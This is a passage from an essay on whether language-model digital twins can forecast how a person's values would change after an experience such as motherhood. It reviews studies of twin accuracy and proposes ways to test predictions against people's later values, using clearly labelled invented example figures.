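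An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for an average of two hours. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, and generated follow-up questions during the conversation. The participants then took the survey, a personality test, five economic games with real money at stake and five published experiments. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped heavily with the interview or with one another, and tested the twins on 150 core questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies, using the sample's most common answer to each question as the uninformed guess.

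| What the model had | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
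| The same, after fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic personas and people's own short descriptions of themselves were hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The interviews helped much more. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic traits. Only the fine-tuned model, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the test questions. Ana's twin could not have the same advantage for questions about her own future, though it could learn from mothers who had answered them.

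The twins did much worse at predicting people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The two-hour interviews therefore helped the model a good deal in predicting what people would say, but not what they would do with money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when incentives change. Ana's question is partly about behaviour, such as whether she would turn down a promotion for her daughter, so this failure may matter more to her than the success with the survey.

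### Good averages, weak individuals

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a much less favorable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked each person's digital twin the same questions. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and was given the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

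The researchers measured accuracy across 164 outcomes by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose exactly in line with the people's, and 0 would mean no relation.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
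| Nothing; random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic traits raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. It did raise the correlation to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

Twins can get better at ranking people without predicting any one person's answer more accurately. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographic traits who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A persona gives 3 for both and is off by one each time. Twins that give 3 and 5 are also off by one each time, but they rank the two people correctly. Such twins might correctly predict that Ana would change more than her sister did and still be wrong about how much.

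*Too little variation* was the most consistent fault. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to what the same model gave with no personal information than to the answers of the person it was imitating. Toubia and colleagues had seen an extreme case in which people were split between two lotteries, but every twin picked the safer one. If Ana's AI ran 1,000 twins of different women and 950 of them put family first, that agreement could easily come from the model's own tendencies rather than from the women's views.

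A model can have low average error even if it barely distinguishes one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many models with small errors gave everyone scores near the average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

*Stereotyping* is a related fault. When the twins departed from the model's usual answer, they mostly gave the answer that would be expected from people with the same demographic traits. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Ana, with her degree and her job, might get a more accurate twin than a cleaner who left school at 16.

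The twins knew more and were more sensible than the people they imitated. In Toubia and colleagues' study, 98.8% of the twins gave the right number, 54, when asked to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that was half as likely to kill them as the flu it prevented, but only 4% of twins did. When Ana is in her third month of little sleep, her twin might still make the decisions of a well-rested person who had read many parenting manuals.

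Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations on questions where one answer sounds more respectable, and some signs that twins preferred that answer. This is a serious weakness when asking about parenthood, because "I regret having her" is among the least respectable answers a mother can give.

The two groups' results conflict less than they appear to. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests and found the same fault in demographic personas, which agreed more often with a model given no information about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with that model (64%). The extra information also raised the spread of answers from 70% of the human level to 87%. Across eight distortions of this kind, it closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the personas and real people, though it did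 not reduce excessive rationality in the games.

The newer model may explain some of the difference, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better than GPT-4.1. The difference in questions probably explains more. Park's twins predicted long-standing attitudes from a conversation about the person's life and, in the best condition, also from that person's answers to other parts of the same survey. Peng's twins were asked about unfamiliar situations, and their files contained little relevant information.

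Better use of the same files might not help much there. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard statistical method on the files together with up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Asking what Ana would value as a mother is asking about an unfamiliar situation, so Peng's results are probably the better guide to how well her twin would answer.

### A model of how people choose

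Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and has to learn which pays better. Centaur doesn't imitate anyone in particular, though some accounts group it with digital twins.

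Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. For people whose data was not used in training, it gave the choices they made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama before fine-tuning and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. It beat the specialised models in every experiment but one.

Centaur is interesting for Ana's purposes because it follows people as experience changes what they do, whereas a twin works from a fixed file. But an hour with two slot machines changes someone's beliefs about the machines, not how much she cares about winning. It is also unclear how much we can learn from Centaur's success about how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that a model that predicts people's behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it, and argues that interpreting the results requires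 looking closely at the training data. When Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur instead of GPT, the twins did worse, perhaps because Llama, which Centaur is built on, is a weaker model, or because the questions looked too different from those Centaur had trained on.

### Future selves and patients who cannot speak

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that benchmarks for digital twins mainly show how well the twins predict answers that researchers have withheld from them. Those are all questions the person could already answer. Ana can't yet say what she would value after ten years as a mother, so a twin that matched her perfectly at 31 might still be useless for her question.

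Some systems do imitate a person in a state she hasn't reached. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson et al., 2024) let people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulated version of themselves at 60. Users described their lives so far, including a low point and a turning point, and the career, finances and family they hoped to have. GPT-3.5 turned these descriptions into memories for the simulated older self. For instance, someone who hoped to teach biology in Boston chatted with a simulated retired teacher who remembered helping a struggling student pass. The system also edited the user's photograph to make them look older.

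The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with their future self, chat with an ordinary assistant, fill in the life questionnaire without a chat, or only complete the surveys before and after. They analysed data from 344 of the 400 participants. Those who talked to a future self reported less anxiety and felt more connected to the person they would become.

The study measured how the conversation affected people's feelings, not whether the future self was accurate. Checking its accuracy would take more than 30 years, and the design makes accuracy unlikely. The instructions describe the user as "a successful" member of her chosen profession and call for the future self's happiest family stories. Ana would meet a contented mother if she wrote that she hoped for a daughter, or a woman who had enjoyed her freedom if she wrote that she hoped to stay childless. Either might calm her, but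 she would learn only what she had hoped for at 31. The future self does warn her that life may turn out differently, but it doesn't say how.

Doctors face a related problem when a patient can no longer say which treatment she wants. She may never have been in her current condition before, and may have said little about it. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model that would learn from material about one patient and estimate what she would choose.

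Researchers could test such a predictor on healthy people fairly easily by asking them whether they would want to be kept alive after a severe stroke, withholding their answers from the model, and checking whether it reproduced them. Success would show that the model could predict what healthy people think about strokes. But people who have lived with the effects of a stroke for five years may think differently, just as people who have been blind for years may think differently about blindness than students wearing blindfolds.

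That limitation is less serious for doctors than for Ana, who wants to know about values she doesn't have yet. Doctors deciding for an unconscious patient usually try to respect the values the patient had while still able to choose, so a good model of the patient's earlier self may be what they need.

Lang's proposal for a personal AI adviser has the same limit. The adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and would revise both, partly because transformative experiences can change what people care about. If Ana had a child, the adviser could learn her new values, but only after she had acquired them.

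### Asking Ana's twin about ten years of parenthood

Suppose a researcher gives a model Ana's interview and questionnaire, tells it that ten years have passed and that she has a nine-year-old daughter called Mia, and asks what matters most to her now. The model, answering as Ana, says that nothing could have prepared her for how much she loves Mia. It adds that she still likes her job but no longer minds who gets promoted, and that her sister was right about the lack of sleep.

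Ana would probably find this convincing because it sounds like her and mentions her sister and the promotion, which are details from her file. But the claim that she no longer minds about promotion could have come from any of the many parents who have written something similar online.

The model could have arrived at it by repeating what parents commonly say and adding details from Ana's life. Or it could have derived the change from facts about Ana, such as how she copes without sleep and why she wanted the promotion, and from some understanding of how raising a child changes people. Both methods might produce the same sentence, but Ana would need the second to learn anything about herself that she couldn't learn from a parenting forum.

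Recitation still has some value as a cheap survey of parents. The survey is biased because it covers only people who write about their children, and only what they are willing to publish. A mother who regrets her decision, for example, may never write about it.

Park and colleagues looked at how interviews helped their twins and found at least two processes. Sometimes the model retrieved an answer already in the transcript, even though the interviewer had asked about something else. At other times it inferred one. If a participant mentioned being a full-time student, for instance, the model could infer that he probably had no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the remaining half, the model presumably had to rely on general knowledge about people.

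Ana's interview can't contain her values at 41, so the model can't retrieve them, but it might be able to infer some of them. If she told the interviewer that bad nights make her short-tempered and that she likes her job mainly for her coworkers' company, the model could reason that the first year would be hard and that she would miss the office more than the work. It would then be deriving something that wasn't in the interview, but only about the parts of her future that resemble her past.

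The simulator hypothesis, which Bereska and Gavves (2023) set out in *Taming Simulators*, is also a theoretical reason to expect more. It holds that a model trained hard enough to predict text will end up simulating the processes that produced it. To predict what a tired mother will write next, for example, a model may do best by representing how tiredness affects her. If that is right, a strong enough model might simulate how Ana would change instead of repeating other people's accounts of how they changed.

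But nobody knows how much training is enough, and a model can easily predict stock phrases without simulating anyone. The training also rewards predicting what mothers write, which isn't always what they value. Peng and colleagues found one sign that twins reproduce material from their training data. The twins strongly favoured the default option in a well-known experiment, as people do, but not in a new experiment designed to show the same effect. The researchers suspect that the training data included the results of the well-known experiment. Parenthood is one of the most written-about experiences, so a twin has more training text to reproduce about it than about almost anything else.

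The researcher could take the twin through the decade month by month instead of jumping to the end, so that it would have to react to particular events, such as Mia's fever or a new manager. But this would change only the model's notes about Ana, not its weights. For each update to the notes, the model would have to predict how the month had affected her, much as the model did in Atif and colleagues' simulated conversations, so the decade could consist of 120 small recitations instead of one large one.

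### A test that could tell the two apart

The cheapest test is to change Ana's file and see whether the answer changes in the right places. The researcher makes one version in which she copes well with broken nights instead of badly, and another in which she prefers tea to coffee instead of the reverse. Then he asks the twin 1,000 times, for each version, whether family or work matters more to her at 41. These invented figures show the share of replies that put family first:

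| Ana's file | A model that recites | A model that derives |
|---|---|---|
| As she gave it | 80% | 62% |
| She copes well with broken nights | 80% | 71% |
| She prefers tea | 80% | 62% |

With 1,000 replies for each version, a difference of more than about four percentage points is unlikely to be chance. If the replies don't change between versions, the details that set Ana apart are not affecting them. If changing the detail about tea shifts the replies as much as changing the detail about sleep, the model is responding to irrelevant details. This is a real risk because the format of a profile can change a simulated character's choices, so the researcher should also reword each version several times.

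A model could pass this test by reciting a more specific rule. Many parents have written that poor sleepers find babies hard, and the model might apply that rule to Ana without working out her response. A harder version uses facts that suggest one response separately and the opposite response together. Suppose Ana's file records that broken nights make her short-tempered, but also that she once nursed a sick friend through weeks of them and came out closer to him than to anyone. The stock rule suggests that a baby would wear her down. Together, the two facts suggest that she becomes attached to people by looking after them through bad nights. A model that derives her response should predict this attachment, while one that recites rules about poor sleepers probably won't.

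Passing would still not prove the twin right, because it could respond to all the relevant facts and exaggerate the effect of each. To show that it was right, researchers would have to compare its answers with the values people hold after going through the experience.

In the most convincing test, researchers would train a language model on text that excludes everything people wrote about an experience after going through it. They would then use the model to build twins, ask the twins how the experience would change them, and compare the answers with the excluded accounts. If the twins predicted changes that the accounts describe and that outsiders don't expect, the twins couldn't have been repeating those accounts.

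Binz and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They kept every study of logical reasoning out of Centaur's fine-tuning data, and Centaur still predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did. But Llama's original training data presumably included a great deal about logic, so a strict test would have to filter that data too.

This is close to impossible for parenthood, because parents' experiences appear in novels, news stories and advice columns as well as forums. It would be more practical with something rarer, such as getting used to a cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound. Researchers could find and remove most of the first-hand accounts, although training a capable model from scratch for one experiment would be very expensive. If that model's twins then predicted what implant users report, Ana would have more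 reason to take her own twin seriously. She still couldn't rule out that her twin was repeating what other mothers had said about having children.

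## Checking simulated values against people's later values

Ana can't check a forecast of her values at 41 until she is 41, which is too late to help her choose. But researchers could test whether the method works for other women. They would record the values of a large group of women before any of them has a child, simulate ten years of motherhood for each woman using only that early information, and seal the predictions. Ten years later, they would ask the women who had become mothers the same questions and compare their answers with the predictions.

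The first measurement has to come early, because people start to change before the event. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven long-running surveys covering 196,256 people. People were slightly more agreeable and conscientious than usual two years before they married. Parents' self-esteem rose in the year before a birth, so researchers who recruited women in late pregnancy would miss some of the change.

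The timing of the later measurement also matters. *Rational transformative decision-making* describes British data in which women's life satisfaction rose up to the birth, fell by the time the child was two, and stayed low for years. Values can also change temporarily. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* cites a study of Finnish adolescents who cared more about security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but soon returned to their earlier level. The researchers should therefore ask the mothers several times over the decade.

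They also need to follow women who don't have a child, because people change as they age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites a German analysis in which people gave less importance to work as they got older. If mothers care less about their careers at 41 than they did at 31, some of that drop might have happened anyway.

### Why a score of 80% can mean nothing

Suppose 1,000 women say whether family or career matters more to them, and 800 give the same answer ten years after having a child. A model that predicts no change for anyone scores 80%, but it is wrong about all 200 women who changed, whom the simulation is supposed to identify.

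A more useful model could score lower. Suppose it predicts that 250 women will change, and 120 of them do. It is right about those 120 and roughly 670 of the 800 who stayed the same, so it scores 79%. This is less accurate than assuming that nobody changes, even though the model found 60% of the women who did.

*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important six things were to them. At least 80% of people gave stable ratings throughout for five of these, including comfort and independence, but only 61% did for extending life. A model that copied everyone's first answer would do well on five questions and badly on the sixth, even though it contained no information about how illness affects people.

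Copying a person's first answer is also hard to beat. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reanalysed the answers that Toubia and colleagues collected for their digital twins, which had a normalised accuracy of about 88%. It isolated the part of each answer that was stable and peculiar to one person on one question. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of that part, while the language model, which hadn't seen those answers, recovered 10%. The earlier answers were only about two weeks old, so their advantage would probably shrink over ten years, but a model meant to predict change must first match them.

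Some apparent changes in values come from people answering inconsistently. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, moved to the other side of the scale 8.1% of the time. If 20% of the women in Ana's study switch over ten years and 8% would have switched within ten days, about 14% have really changed, assuming random switches are equally common in everyone. With one language model, simulated people built in several standard ways switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, although a new method reduced this to 7.4%. A researcher who asked an inconsistent model for Ana's values at 31 and again at 41 would see changes that had nothing to do with motherhood.

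### Measuring the change itself

A better test compares the predicted change with the real one. If a woman rates the importance of her work at 8 out of 10 before having a child and 5 afterwards, her change is −3. The researchers can then ask how far each prediction was from the real change, and compare the model's average error with that of a simpler method:

gain = 1 − (model's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

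A gain of zero means that the model did no better than the baseline, and 100% means that it made no errors. The study needs three baselines. The first assumes that nobody changes, the second gives every woman the average change among earlier mothers, and the third is the woman's own forecast, which researchers can get by asking her at the start. These invented figures show how the comparison works:

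| | Real change | No change | Average change | Her own forecast | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Second woman | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Third woman | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fourth woman | −4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Average error | | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The simulation improves on assuming no change by about 63%, on the average by about 50%, and on the women's own forecasts by about 40%. To beat the first baseline, a model only needs to capture that new mothers tend to care less about work. To beat the second, it must get something right about which mothers change most. The third matters most to Ana, because she doesn't need a simulation that predicts her future less accurately than she can.

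A model that only beats a weak baseline can easily be mistaken for a successful one. Cantrell and colleagues predicted hundreds of life outcomes and found that their complex procedure usually did little better than a simple one, even for the most predictable outcomes.

The researchers should also report the correlation between predicted and real change, which shows whether the women with the largest predicted changes also changed most in reality. In the table it is 0.95, far higher than they should expect from real data. But a model can get a fairly high correlation even if its predictions use no information about the women. Someone who rates her work at 10 can only go down, and she may have answered on an unusually good day. Someone who rates it at 2 is more likely to go up. So a model that predicts the same later rating for every woman will often be right that high ratings will fall and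 low ratings will rise.

If ratings vary equally on both occasions and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of r, this uninformed model's predictions correlate with the real changes at

√((1 − r)/2)

When r is 0.6, the result is 0.45. Digital twins' answers tend to cluster around the average, so this effect alone could make them look good at predicting change. To correct for it, researchers can compare women who gave the same first answer and use that group's average change as the baseline.

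### How much people change after major events

Researchers usually express these changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. A change of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies of events such as education, emigration and war. The overall effect was 0.33, but results varied so much between studies that Pop and David don't treat this as a single effect that applies everywhere. They also grouped the values into four clusters and looked separately at studies in which only time passed.

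| Values | All events combined | Time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for other people and the world | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Security, tradition and conformity | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Achievement, power and pleasure | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Stimulation and self-direction | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In three of the four clusters, values changed more with time alone than with the events, so Pop and David warn that time may explain part of what looks like an event's effect. The largest figure in the review, 0.94, was for the effect of war and terrorism on security and tradition, and it came from only three samples. The review includes research on having a baby but gives no separate result for it, so Ana can't learn from it how much parenthood changes people's values.

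Haehner and colleagues report results for parenthood, though for personality and life satisfaction rather than values. Their analysis controlled for ageing and for stable differences between people. Among 16,419 people who had a child, openness to new experience was 0.09 standard deviations lower one year after the birth and 0.07 lower after two years. Life satisfaction was 0.16 higher after one year and 0.08 higher after two. Across the ten events they studied, the statistically significant changes averaged 0.05 for personality traits and 0.13 for life satisfaction.

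On average, the events explained only 0.06% of the variation in people's scores over time beyond the effect of age. The figure is low partly because many people in the analysis never experienced the event being studied. It also reflects only average effects. The simulation would be most valuable if motherhood made half of all women much more ambitious and the other half much less, but the average change would then be zero.

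*Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* reviewed 23 studies with 82,374 participants and concluded that researchers had yet to identify factors that reliably explain why some people change and others don't. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) followed 623 people and found that the effects depended on age, gender, how people saw the event, how long ago it happened and even how the researchers measured personality. Ana's AI would have to account for these differences, which studies of tens of thousands of people haven't reliably explained.

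Even average changes are hard to predict from earlier research. Haehner and colleagues derived 25 hypotheses from *Life Events and Personality Change* (2023), a meta-analysis of 44 studies by Bühler, Orth and colleagues. A few held up, such as a fall in openness after marriage, but overall the hypotheses were not significantly related to the results. If the average change among earlier mothers is this unreliable, the second baseline may be easier to beat than it looks, and a model that beats it in one survey may not beat it in the next.

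### How well people foresee their own reactions

The third baseline depends on how well women can predict their own later values. Psychologists have mostly studied predictions about feelings, which they call affective forecasting. The best-known finding is that people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people picture the central part of an event, such as the sunset on a beach holiday, and overlook other parts, such as the sunburn. They also adapt faster than they expect.

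The errors can be fairly large even for minor events. In one experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 42 people predicted how happy they would be if someone accepted their offer in an allocation task. On average, they predicted a happiness of 7.05 but reported 6.35 when it happened, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. They also overestimated how bad a rejection would feel.

But people don't always overestimate their feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which they underestimated them or predicted them accurately. The wording of the question also seems to matter, since people are better at predicting how they will feel about an event than how they will feel in general. Ana may therefore predict quite well how happy she would be about Mia, but much less well how happy she would be overall.

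These findings also bear on Paul's claim that people cannot imagine some experiences in advance. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* criticises her account using a meta-analysis that compares people's forecasts for transformative and other experiences. This sensibly tests part of her claim, but it covers only feelings. A woman might correctly predict that she would be content without foreseeing what she would care about.

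Research on medical treatment comes closer to wishes and values. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their current condition. Fewer would accept them when asked to imagine being terminally ill or dependent on others. Perhaps people underestimate how much they would want to go on living in a condition they haven't experienced. But those conditions may also be worse than their current one, and the comparison doesn't show what the same patients wanted once they were in them.

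Studies that do follow patients find a lot of change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies, and in ten of them at least half the patients changed their preferences. Mood and other temporary factors influenced the changes, as did patients' understanding of their prognosis. Studies that asked more often also found more instability, partly because each follow-up gives patients another chance to depart from their first answer. If a patient has a 10% chance of doing so at each follow-up, independently of the others, she has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five.

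Most of this research concerns specific treatments. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, only four studies covered more general goals of care. Ana's question about family and work is also general, so her answer might be steadier than a patient's view of ventilators. The treatment studies show that predicting no change can work well for one question and poorly for another, so the researchers have to calculate the baselines separately for each question.

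### What language models have predicted so far

Nobody appears to have published the full test, which needs values measured before and after an experience, predictions for each individual, all three baselines, and a check that the model hadn't learned the results in training. Several studies from 2026 carried out parts of it.

The closest study is Ziems, Held and colleagues' *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026). They used survey answers from the same Americans in six waves between 1986 and 2019. They gave language models a person's answers from the first five waves and had them predict an answer from the last. The best of 35 models was right 65% of the time. They estimate that another five percentage points would require more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% if current trends continued. They tested only models with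 no training beyond the initial text prediction, so newer reasoning models might do better.

The main results don't include how often people repeated their previous answer, so we can't tell whether the 65% reflects any foresight. If 70% of people gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011, copying their 2011 answers would have been more accurate than every model. The main results also don't include a check for leakage, which would occur if a model had learned about the later answers during training. Articles about a survey's findings appear in ordinary web text, though individual answers rarely do.

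Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether twins respond to the passage of time. They built twins of people who had answered surveys repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The twins' accuracy on the tenth survey was mostly between 75% and 80%. They then varied the date and the news in the prompt, sometimes using invented events. One model's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8% throughout, and only one of the four models did noticeably worse when given a past date or invented events. The models usually recognised the date they had been given, but it made little difference to their accuracy. A twin like this might also recognise that Ana has been a mother for ten years and still answer much as it would have before.

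Models can do better at predicting what happens to people. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of someone's history, it correctly predicted both the next major event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best alternative. Most of the advantage came from predicting the timing, since the figures for the event alone were 61.6% and 58.2%. A model like this could help an AI choose realistic events for Ana's runs, but the test doesn't show whether it can predict how those events would change her values.

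Other studies do predict values, but for whole populations. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trained models on earlier waves of the World Values Survey and added information about major events to predict later answers from groups in China and the United States. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared language models with survey results from about 1999 to 2023. It found that the models represented differences between countries much better than changes within them, a gap that a single accuracy score would hide. A model could likewise describe how mothers differ from childless women but fail to predict how one woman would change after having a child.

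Leakage is easier to prevent than to detect afterwards. The researchers can use a model whose training ended before the second measurement and give it no internet access, so that neither the women's later answers nor any article about them could reach it. Existing surveys would give results much sooner, because people have already lived through the years in question, but a recent model's training data may include reports of the findings. Running a ten-year test without leakage would mean waiting ten years, and by then the model would be badly out of date. A two-year test that uses the next wave of an existing survey seems a reasonable compromise.

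### Limits that better data won't remove

People choose many of their experiences. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study of English police trainees which suggests that people who already hold certain values are more likely to develop them further in training. Similarly, most of the mothers in the test will have wanted a child, while Ana is so unsure that she asked for a simulation. Researchers can match each mother with a childless woman who seemed equally likely to have a baby, but only on the characteristics they measured. They could also compare women whose fertility treatment succeeded with women whose treatment failed, since chance plays a larger part in which of them had a child, but all of those women wanted a child too.

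Follow-up can check predictions only about the life a woman actually leads. Suppose the AI predicts that the importance Ana gives her work would fall by three points if she became a mother and by one if she remained childless. Follow-up might show that the ratings of mothers like her fell by three and those of childless women like her by one. But the mothers' ratings might have fallen by three even if they had remained childless, and nobody can observe those lives to check. A large randomised study could in principle establish the average effect of an experience, but nobody can randomly assign motherhood, and even such a study wouldn't reveal the effect on each woman.

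Reading the prediction may also change Ana's life. The researchers keep the predictions sealed during the test, but Ana will read hers. If she learns that 62% of her counterparts put family first, she may feel freer to leave her job, or she may keep it to prove them wrong. The researchers could measure this effect by showing a random half of the women their predictions. They would learn how women react on average, but Ana might react differently.

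For an experience that nobody has had, such as living for 300 years, there are no later values to compare with the predictions. The best substitute would be to test the method on many known experiences, as varied as possible. Success with parenthood, emigration and blindness would be some reason to trust the method on a new experience, but the new one might change people in a way none of the others did.

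The test could also cause the same harm that people worry the simulation itself would cause. The AI would need to simulate a million years of life to estimate probabilities for 1,000 women with 100 detailed runs each. If the counterparts were persons, the researchers would have created 100,000 of them just to find out whether the method worked.

### Whether correctly predicted values deserve authority

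If the method's predictions still beat all three baselines for both mothers and childless women, that would show that the AI can predict what women come to value. But a model could predict the wishes of Yudkowsky's heroin addict just as accurately, so accurate predictions would not show that those later values should guide Ana's decision.

Doctors face this problem when a patient changes her mind. Suppose a woman says at 60 that she would refuse a ventilator if she became dependent on others, but at 70 she is dependent and accepts one. Her change of mind doesn't show that she was wrong at 60. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes instead of relying on wishes documented earlier. That makes sense when the patient can still speak for herself and will live with the result. But Ana's later self can't speak yet, and what Ana decides now will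 determine which later self comes to exist.

Accuracy is still necessary, because Ana can't learn what she would really value from a wrong prediction. Follow-up could also give some evidence of whether those values deserve weight. The researchers could ask mothers why their values changed and have Shemmer's trusted outsiders judge the explanations. They could also check whether a mother still ranks her work low once her child sleeps through the night, which would help distinguish a new value from exhaustion.

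Asking each woman whether her earlier or later values now seem wiser would help less, because both mothers and childless women would probably favor their current values.
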